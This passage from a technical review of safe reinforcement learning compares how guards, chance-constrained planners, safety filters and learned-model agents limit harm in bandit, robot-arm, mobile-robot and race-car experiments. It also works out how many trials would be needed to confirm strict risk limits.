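| 2 | 0.017 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.45 | above 0.99 |

With $\Delta=0.1$, the guard approves arms with an average reward of up to 2, so the risk over a whole episode is at most about 0.35. With $\Delta=0.2$, it would also approve arms with an average reward of 3, and the risk could reach 0.97. If a designer divided a maximum total risk of 0.01 equally among the 25 steps, the limit would be 0.0004 per step, and the guard would approve only arms with an average reward of zero.

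The guard that used the posterior average also prevented all explosions at low limits and allowed many at higher limits. It generally earned less reward than the guard that used the true risk.

### The effect of the plausibility cut-off

The performance of the guard with the plausible set depended strongly on $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ close to 1, its plausible set contained few hypotheses besides the most probable one, and the guard rarely blocked an arm and allowed many explosions. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at $\Delta=0.1$ and high values of $\kappa$, reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. At intermediate values of $\kappa$, the guard did about as well as the one that used the posterior average, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward and sometimes the reverse.

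With $\kappa$ close to 0, the guard blocked nearly everything, and so did the guard based on the single cautious hypothesis. To guarantee that the true vector stays in the plausible set with 95 percent probability, $\kappa$ must be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005. At the start, the plausible set then contains all 1,024 vectors, including the one in which every feature adds reward. Under that hypothesis, an arm with three features has an average reward of 3 and a risk of 0.13, so a guard with $\Delta=0.1$ blocks it. In 57 percent of episodes, all ten arms have three or more features, and the guard ends the episode before the agent can act and get the observations that could have made the guard less cautious.

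Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guard's estimate was at least as high as the true risk when the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with blocking and explosions turned off. At larger values of $\kappa$, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this result came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a guard with a high $\kappa$ usually underestimated the risk.

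An arm is dangerous when unusually many of its features give reward. A plausible explanation for this pattern is that, until the agent has enough data to identify such an arm, the most probable hypotheses will often predict a more ordinary number of rewarding features. These errors are especially harmful because an agent that learns which arms give the most reward will favour the ones most likely to explode.

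The simulation probably makes the posterior average look better than it would in practice, because Bengio and colleagues drew the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. This made the posterior average's risk estimates correct on average. If every feature always added to the reward, an agent with this prior would estimate the risk of an arm with four features at 0.07 before seeing any rewards. A guard with $\Delta=0.1$ would approve the arm, although its true risk is 0.45. The guard with a very small $\kappa$ would block it. When the prior is right, a simulation can measure how much reward the agent loses through this extra caution, but not how much harm the caution would prevent if the prior were wrong.

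Caution need not reduce reward as much as it does in the bandit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents with a shield, which is a filter similar to these guards but uses transition probabilities estimated during learning instead of an exact posterior. When the shield changed, the agents' reward recovered as their policies adapted to it. Agents without a shield were generally less safe despite a strong penalty for harm, because frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalty. The paper also argues against trying to estimate every transition perfectly, since exploration is risky. This advice is harder to follow when the task is mapping, as for a rover sent to map Mars, than when an agent needs only one safe route to a goal.

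### Learning under a cost limit

Lee and colleagues tested a planner that limits the expected discounted cost instead of the probability of harm. The agent knows everything about its environment except how often its actions slip. They used three tasks with a finite number of states:

- In the chain, the agent moves along five states. One action costs 1 each time and earns 10 at the far end. The other is free and earns 2 anywhere.
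- In the maze, the agent collects flags and takes them to a goal. Every action costs 1 except waiting at the start, which Kim and colleagues, who introduced this version, describe as a battery-charging station.
- In the cliff task, the agent earns 20 for reaching a goal and loses 10 if it falls. Being on the cliff or one square from it costs 2, and being two squares away costs 1.

Only part of the belief calculation is exact, because after each exact update the agent replaces its belief with one from a finite set of sampled beliefs. Lee and colleagues collected this set by letting an agent act at random for 50 steps, while the tests lasted 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The agent's belief can therefore never become much more precise than 50 observations allow, which for a slip probability of 0.2 means a standard deviation of about 0.06.

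The table compares their linear program with the dynamic program of Kim and colleagues, for agents that know the slip probability is the same for every state and action.

| Task | Cost limit | Linear program: reward | Linear program: cost | Dynamic program: reward | Dynamic program: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 339.8 | 91.3 | 355.9 | 99.6 |
| Chain | 50 | 289.9 | 48.4 | 243.5 | 50.0 |
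| Chain | 25 | 235.1 | 23.7 | 218.5 | 25.0 |
| Maze | 18 | 0.96 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 18.0 |
| Cliff | 100 | 166.2 | 64.8 | 121.2 | 91.9 |
| Cliff | 50 | 160.9 | 44.7 | 53.0 | 44.4 |
| Cliff | 30 | 150.2 | 26.0 | −104.5 | 54.6 |

The linear program kept the average cost below the limit in every case. The dynamic program stayed below it or very close to it on the chain and in the maze, but on the cliff with a limit of 30, its average cost was 54.6 and it lost a great deal of reward. The most likely cause is that Kim and colleagues' planner approximates the values of future beliefs, a problem they had warned about. The planner can therefore exceed the limit even when the agent counts its observations correctly.

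A stricter limit reduced reward more on the chain than on the cliff. On the chain, lowering the limit from 100 to 25 reduced the reward of the linear program's agent by about 31 percent, because the only way to earn the large reward is to take actions that count against the limit. On the cliff, lowering it from 100 to 30 reduced the reward by only about 10 percent, because the agent could take a detour away from the edge.

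On the chain with a limit of 50, the agent earned 276 instead of 290 when each action had its own unknown slip probability, and its cost was only 44.4. Lee and colleagues explain that an agent with more unknowns has to act more conservatively to stay within the limit. Kim and colleagues list an ideal value of 297 for the chain with this limit, presumably what an agent could earn if it knew the slip probability from the start. The agent with a single unknown, which earned 290, lost little by comparison.

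The true slip probabilities in these tests were fixed at 0.2 on the chain and 0.1 in the other two tasks, so the results apply to particular environments rather than to an average over the prior. The priors still helped the agent, because they were spread over all slip probabilities and correctly described which other facts were certain. No test included a kind of slip that the designer had left out.

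The fourth task was balancing a pole on a cart, with a limit on the cart's distance from the middle of the track. Lee and colleagues simplified this problem further by grouping the continuous positions and speeds into 256 representative states. The agent lost reward whenever the pole tipped too far or the cart went out of range. As the limit fell from 50 to 40 to 30, the average reward fell from −0.51 to −1.12 to −3.19. Lee and colleagues note that the agent kept the cart nearer the middle by tolerating falls. If a fall were irreversible, the designer would have to limit the probability of a fall, because the stricter distance limit made falls more common.

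## Experiments with sampled and learned beliefs

When an agent plans with a sampled or learned belief, an experiment measures the combined effect of the constraint, the planner and the error in the belief, so a violation alone does not show which of the three caused it. Many of the experiments are also small. Eleven runs without an accident are weak evidence of safety, because an agent with a 20 percent chance of an accident in each run would complete all eleven without one about 9 percent of the time.

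### A box and an uncertain slot

Enwerem and colleagues simulated a robot arm that pushes a box into a partly filled bookcase. The slot leaves 8.75 mm free on each side of the box, but the robot's initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm in each direction. If the robot aimed at this estimate, the box would fit between the sides about 53 percent of the time. The robot represents its belief about the slot with 16 particles and reweights them whenever its camera detects a marker on the bookcase.

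The safety margin is the smallest of three quantities: the clearance beyond a 2 mm buffer, how far the contact force is below 80 newtons, and how far the load on the grip is below the same limit. At a safety level of 0.95, the exact constraint would allow at most a 5 percent chance that this margin becomes negative during the next 0.6 seconds. The baseline controller plans with the average slot position instead of the whole belief and tolerates a slightly negative margin.

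| | Level 0.50 | Level 0.90 | Level 0.95 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful insertions | 55% | 73% | 82% | 50% |
| Runs with contact | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest contact force | 1,118 N | 0 N | 0 N | 1 N |
| Smallest margin | −28.4 mm | −23.4 mm | −23.4 mm | −28.2 mm |

Success increased with caution, as it did for the Mars rover. A robot that keeps the box away from the sides of the slot is also more likely to get it in.

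How safe the robot was depends on whether harm is defined as contact or as a negative margin. No run at the two higher levels ended in contact, but the smallest margin was negative in every column, so each configuration violated the controller's own safety condition at least once. Enwerem and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may arise because they compute clearance from a finite set of points on the surfaces, a simplification they list as a limitation.

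With 16 particles, the safety levels differ very little, since the controller judges the worst outcomes by one particle at 0.95 and by two at 0.90. The experiment also raised the penalty for poor worst-case performance along with the safety level, so the improvement can't be credited to the safety constraint alone.

### What eleven trials can show

Each configuration had 11 trials, so the success rates at the three safety levels correspond to 6, 8 and 9 successes. If the controllers with 6 and 9 successes were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 18 percent of the time. The baseline's 50 percent is impossible with 11 trials, so it must come from a different number of trials or from an error.

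The evidence about contact is somewhat stronger. Three of the 11 runs at the lowest level ended in contact, and none of the 22 at the two higher levels did. If the level made no difference, all three contacts would occur at the lowest level about 3 percent of the time.

That supports the claim that caution reduces contact, but it gives little information about how low the rate becomes. By the same calculation as in the 299-run test, after 11 trials without contact the true rate could still be as high as 24 percent at 95 percent confidence. Pooling the two higher levels as if they were one controller gives 22 trials, which lowers this bound only to 13 percent. A controller with exactly a 5 percent chance of contact on each run would complete 11 runs without contact 57 percent of the time, so the experiment can't confirm a limit of 5 percent, let alone 1 percent.

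The failures at the highest level were probably mild. A successful run had to end within 60 mm of the target, but the reported final distance was 131.8 mm. If that is the average over all 11 runs, the two failures ended at least 45 cm from the target on average. The robot had presumably stopped short or pulled back, which a warehouse could treat as a delay.

Enwerem and colleagues did not vary the planning model independently of the simulated environment, which made the test easier for the robot, and they did not test on hardware. Their controller replaces the hard limit with a penalty, which is one reason it does not guarantee that the constraint is met. Each control step took about 1.2 seconds to compute on one processor core, 24 times as long as the step lasts, so a real arm would need much faster computation.

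### When information lies next to the danger

The robots in the experiments by Vahs and colleagues have known dynamics but unknown positions. The uncertainty is therefore about a changing state rather than a fixed parameter, but like the rover, the robots have to act to find out what is safe.

In the simplest task, a robot starts at an unknown position between −10 and 10 on a line. It must reach the stretch between −1 and 1 and must never get to 10, where the dangerous region begins. Its position sensor is most accurate at the edge of that region. In the second task, a robot on a plane measures its distance from an antenna. Many positions lie at the same distance, so the robot's belief about its position has an irregular shape. In both tasks, a safety filter based on conformal prediction limits the probability of entering the dangerous region to 0.01 in each interval between measurements.

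Vahs and colleagues ran each task 100 times with random starting positions and removed parts of the controller to see what each one contributed.

| Controller | Line: reached goal | Line: entered danger | Antenna: reached goal | Antenna: entered danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards the goal from the average position | 51% | 0% | 53% | 63% |
| The same, with the filter | 51% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
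| Gather information too, without the filter | 100% | 97% | 97% | 59% |
| Gather information too, with the filter | 99% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

The third row shows the results for an agent that values information and has no harm limit. On the line, the agent nearly always found out where it was, but nearly always entered the danger while doing so. Adding the filter removed all of these violations and led to one fewer success in a hundred. In the antenna task, the filter alone kept the robot safe but stuck, because a robot that doesn't know its position can't show that any route to the goal is safe. The robot had to gather information to make progress, and it needed the filter to do that safely.

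Two tree-search planners did much worse. On the line, they entered the danger in 14 to 65 percent of runs, depending on the planner and its time step, and in the antenna task they never reached the goal. Part of this gap arises because these planners limit an expected cost rather than the probability of harm. Vahs and colleagues gave them the distance to the danger as the cost and the distance to the goal as the reward.

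Vahs and colleagues cite ConstrainedZero as a chance-constrained planner but did not compare their filter with it, so their results do not show whether the filter improves on it. ConstrainedZero, the 2024 planner that adjusts its threshold according to its own risk estimates, limits the probability of failure directly and met its safety targets in simulation.

### A fixed limit and a changing risk

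In a third task, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, which does no damage. Its bump sensor gives the wrong reading 1 percent of the time. Vahs and colleagues raised the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 per interval for this task, because the robot, given its initial belief, would not have moved at all under the lower limit.

The experiments varied how quickly the robot had to reduce its uncertainty but kept the filter the same. When it had to do so quickly, successful runs averaged 7.1 metres, and the robot entered the dangerous area in 3 of 100 runs. When it could do so more slowly, it put off some of the bumping until it was nearer the goal. The average path fell to 4.2 metres, and the number of dangerous runs rose to 12. A second version of the controller showed the same pattern, with 3 dangerous runs in 100 when the path was about 7.3 metres long and 13 when it was 4.4.

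Vahs and colleagues attribute this to the neural network that guides the search for information. If the network is inaccurate, a robot that postpones learning may rely on measurements that turn out to provide too little information. The stated limit was the same throughout, so a designer can't judge a mission's risk from the limit alone. The risk also depends on how much the robot learns before it gets close to the danger.

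The limits also apply to each interval, so they allow much more risk over a whole run. A run in the wall task lasts up to 10 seconds, with five measurements per second, which gives up to 50 intervals. With a risk of 0.1 per interval, the guaranteed probability of staying safe over 50 intervals falls to about 0.005, so even 99 dangerous runs in 100 would have been within the guarantee. With 0.01 per interval, the total allowed risk is 39 percent. The measured rates of 0 to 13 percent are far below what the proof allows, so the tests could hardly have contradicted it.

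The filter sometimes prevents the robot from gathering information that would make the filter unnecessary. In one simulated run, the robot bumped into the right-hand wall, leaving two clusters of possible positions, one of them already inside the goal. The direct route to the goal from the other cluster led through the danger, so the filter blocked it and the robot stood still until time ran out. The remedy was to detect when the robot had made no progress for a second, then move it in the direction expected to yield the most information. This worked in the example, but Vahs and colleagues say it is not guaranteed to resolve every such conflict.

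They also tested the method on a floating platform that imitates a robot inside a spacecraft. The platform hovers on air bearings over a smooth floor and finds its position by detecting impacts with the walls. It tracked 8,000 particles and recomputed its safety filter 50 times a second. In one run it bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds, which narrowed its belief enough for it to pass through a corridor. It bumped again after 41 seconds to make sure it would reach the goal. Its network was trained only in simulation, so in this test the planning model did differ from the real machine. But the platform had a map, and a motion-capture system supplied its velocity with artificial noise added. The results are from individual runs, with no violation rate, so they show that the method runs in real time on a real machine but don't provide an estimate of its risk.

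### Thirty versions of the dynamics

A robot that does not know how its actions work needs a belief that covers whole functions. Vignola and colleagues' agent learned to swing up a pendulum, and then a pole on a cart, using a Gaussian process to model the dynamics. The agent had to keep an expected total cost within a budget in every episode. The cost was the pendulum's speed in the first task and the cart's distance from the centre in the second, so neither test involved irreversible harm.

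The agent checked each plan against 30 sampled versions of the dynamics. The theorem behind the method requires far more samples, but the agent still stayed within its budget in every episode over five random seeds and came close to the best possible reward. An agent that checked plans only against the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks.

The theorem assumes that the agent samples 30 complete functions, each of which gives the same prediction whenever the same situation comes up. In the main experiments, the agent instead drew a new prediction at every step, which is faster but treats a fixed unknown as if it were random each time. For example, if the gate is equally likely to always open or never open, the agent would be trapped after ten pushes in about 15 of 30 complete samples. With a new draw for every push, there is only a 3 percent chance that it would be trapped in any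 of the 30 simulated runs.

Vignola and colleagues checked whether this mattered by comparing three ways of sampling from the same Gaussian-process model, with five seeds and five evaluation runs per episode.

| Sampling method | Pendulum: reward | Pendulum: largest excess cost | Cart-pole: reward | Cart-pole: largest excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete functions from the prior, trimmed as data arrive | −190.3 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |
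| Complete functions from the updated posterior | −195.6 | 0 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| A new draw at every step | −185.5 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |

All three methods did about equally well. Only the second had any violations, and their average and standard deviation are exactly what would result if one seed out of five exceeded the budget of 1.5 by about 0.13. So the shortcut did no visible harm in these two tasks, perhaps because their dynamics are smooth and the agent soon has data on most of what it does. A task in which avoiding ruin depends on one unknown fact would be a harder test.

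This comparison also comes closest, among these experiments, to isolating the effect of belief error. A cleaner test would run the same task under the same harm limit with the exact posterior and with an approximation. The exploding bandit would suit this test because its 1,024 hypotheses are easy to enumerate. A designer could replace the exact posterior with 16 particles or a trained network and count the extra explosions.

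### Ensembles of networks

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, so Vignola and colleagues replaced them with an ensemble of five neural networks for larger problems. The networks train on the same data but make somewhat different predictions, and the agent treats their disagreement as its uncertainty. There is no guarantee that any of the five is close to the truth, and Vignola and colleagues describe this version as a heuristic that their theorems do not cover.

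The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a racing car, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The agent trained on recorded data, then continued to learn by acting. It kept its costs within the budget throughout, while MBPO, a standard learning method with no added caution, exceeded the budget in some of the tasks. Five networks were enough on the cart-pole. Larger ensembles kept the agent further from its limit and slightly reduced its reward.

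Each task had 25 runs, made up of five continuations from each of five rounds of training on the recorded data. If the 25 runs were independent, the absence of violations would limit the true violation rate to about 11 percent. If a bad training round instead leads to violations in all five of its continuations, the effective number of trials is closer to five, and the limit is 45 percent. All five rounds also used the same recordings, which a suboptimal and possibly unsafe policy had collected. The reported safety results exclude any accidents during that collection, which a designer also has to count when harm is irreversible.

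The method builds on several years of work with similar learned models. According to Vignola and colleagues, earlier methods tried to guard against the worst plausible model but had to approximate that model with heuristics, which gave up the theoretical guarantee. ActSafe (2025) explores without regard to reward for a fixed number of episodes, then switches to earning reward. On the pendulum, the newer agent converged faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes, because it explores only when following its best plan would yield too little information.

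Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER, the method that switches to a cautious fallback policy, with neural-network models on two standard sets of simulated tasks. The fallback policies were trained either on recorded data or in a simulator. They report that SOOPER clearly outperformed its competitors in safety and reward. Vignola and colleagues later ran SOOPER on their own five tasks. They report that their sampling method earned higher rewards and that only MBPO had cost violations.

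These results do not settle the doubt about SOOPER's safety check, which does not count risks the agent has already survived. In tasks where cost builds up gradually, each costly step uses up some of the budget, so the fallback policy takes over sooner. With all-or-nothing harm, no cost builds up beforehand to trigger this earlier switch. A suitable test would offer the agent a long series of actions that each have a small chance of ending the run, and count how many runs end that way.

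### A race car among tyres

Vignola and colleagues took their hardware test from Wendl and colleagues, who also validated SOOPER on a real machine. A remote-controlled race car has to reach a point behind a pile of tyres, and its controller sends commands 60 times a second. Because of delays in the motors and the motion-capture system, the latest measurement is already out of date, so the agent plans with the last five measurements, 45 numbers in all.

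The agent started from 25,000 recorded steps (about seven minutes) of safe but mediocre driving, then learned over 75 episodes on the real car. The safety budget of 15 limits the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres and deliberately permits light contact. Over three repetitions, the agent earned more reward than its initial policy, and its average energy loss stayed within the budget. A version that used its networks' average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training.

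Because the networks only approximate a real car, this test includes the mismatch between model and environment that the stowing simulation left out. However, it measures the average amount of damage. If one run in twenty ended in a crash with a cost of 300 and the others had zero cost, the average would be exactly 15. Checking a limit on the probability of a crash would require counting crashes, and three repetitions are too few to verify a strict limit. Even if none of the three had included a crash, the true crash rate per repetition could be as high as 63 percent.

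### How many trials a strict limit needs

The table compares the main tests. The last column gives the highest true violation rate compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence, assuming the runs are independent.

| Test | Belief | Stated limit | Trials | Violations | True rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stowing, level 0.95 | 16 particles | 5% per 0.6-second plan | 11 | No contact | 24% |
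| Robot on a line | Particles | 1% per interval | 100 | 0 | 3% |
| Robot with antenna | Particles | 1% per interval | 100 | 2 | 6% |
| Robot among walls, fast learning | Particles | 10% per interval | 100 | 3 | 8% |
| Five benchmark tasks | 5 networks | Average cost | 25 each | None reported | 11% |
| Race car | 5 networks | Average collision energy | 3 | Average within budget | 63% or no bound |

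None of these tests could confirm a limit of 0.01 on the chance of harm over a whole run. As in the test of a finished policy, confirming that limit takes 299 harmless runs, and confirming a limit of 0.001 takes 2,995. The stowing task would need 27 times as many trials for the first limit and 272 times as many for the second.

This many runs is feasible when the system can be reset after a failure. If a run of the floating platform takes 45 seconds, 299 runs take less than four hours and 2,995 take about 37 hours, not counting the time to return the platform to the start. Simulated runs require only computing time, but their results are no better than the simulator.

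### Failures that the experimenters could reset

Every failure in these experiments was reversible. The simulated box can strike the shelf with over 1,000 newtons and be back in the gripper a moment later, and the car can drive again after it hits the tyres. Because trials can continue after a failure, researchers can measure how often failures occur. For example, a researcher can mark an area on the floor as a cliff, count how often the robot enters it, and use the result to estimate how often the robot would fall off a real one. The estimate is fair if the robot behaves the same way at the marked area as it would at a real edge.

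A reset also lets an agent that learns between episodes use data from one failure to avoid the next. The car that hits the tyres in one episode may avoid them for the rest of the day, so its average cost over 75 episodes looks low. If the first collision had destroyed the car, there would have been no later episodes. The relevant figure is therefore the share of complete learning runs in which the event happens at least once, which an average cost per episode does not provide.

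Even if an agent respects its limit, a risk of 0.01 in each of 75 episodes gives a probability of about 0.53 of at least one accident. To keep the total risk at 0.01, the designer would have to hold the risk per episode to about 0.00013. Confirming that the total risk is no higher than 0.01 takes 299 complete learning runs without an accident, or 22,425 episodes, compared with the 225 that the race car drove.

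Running the test on real robots is expensive because failures destroy them. A policy with a true risk of 2 percent per run would destroy about six robots in 299 runs if each were replaced and the test continued. The designer could stop and reject the policy after the first loss, but would then have learned only that the risk is not negligible.
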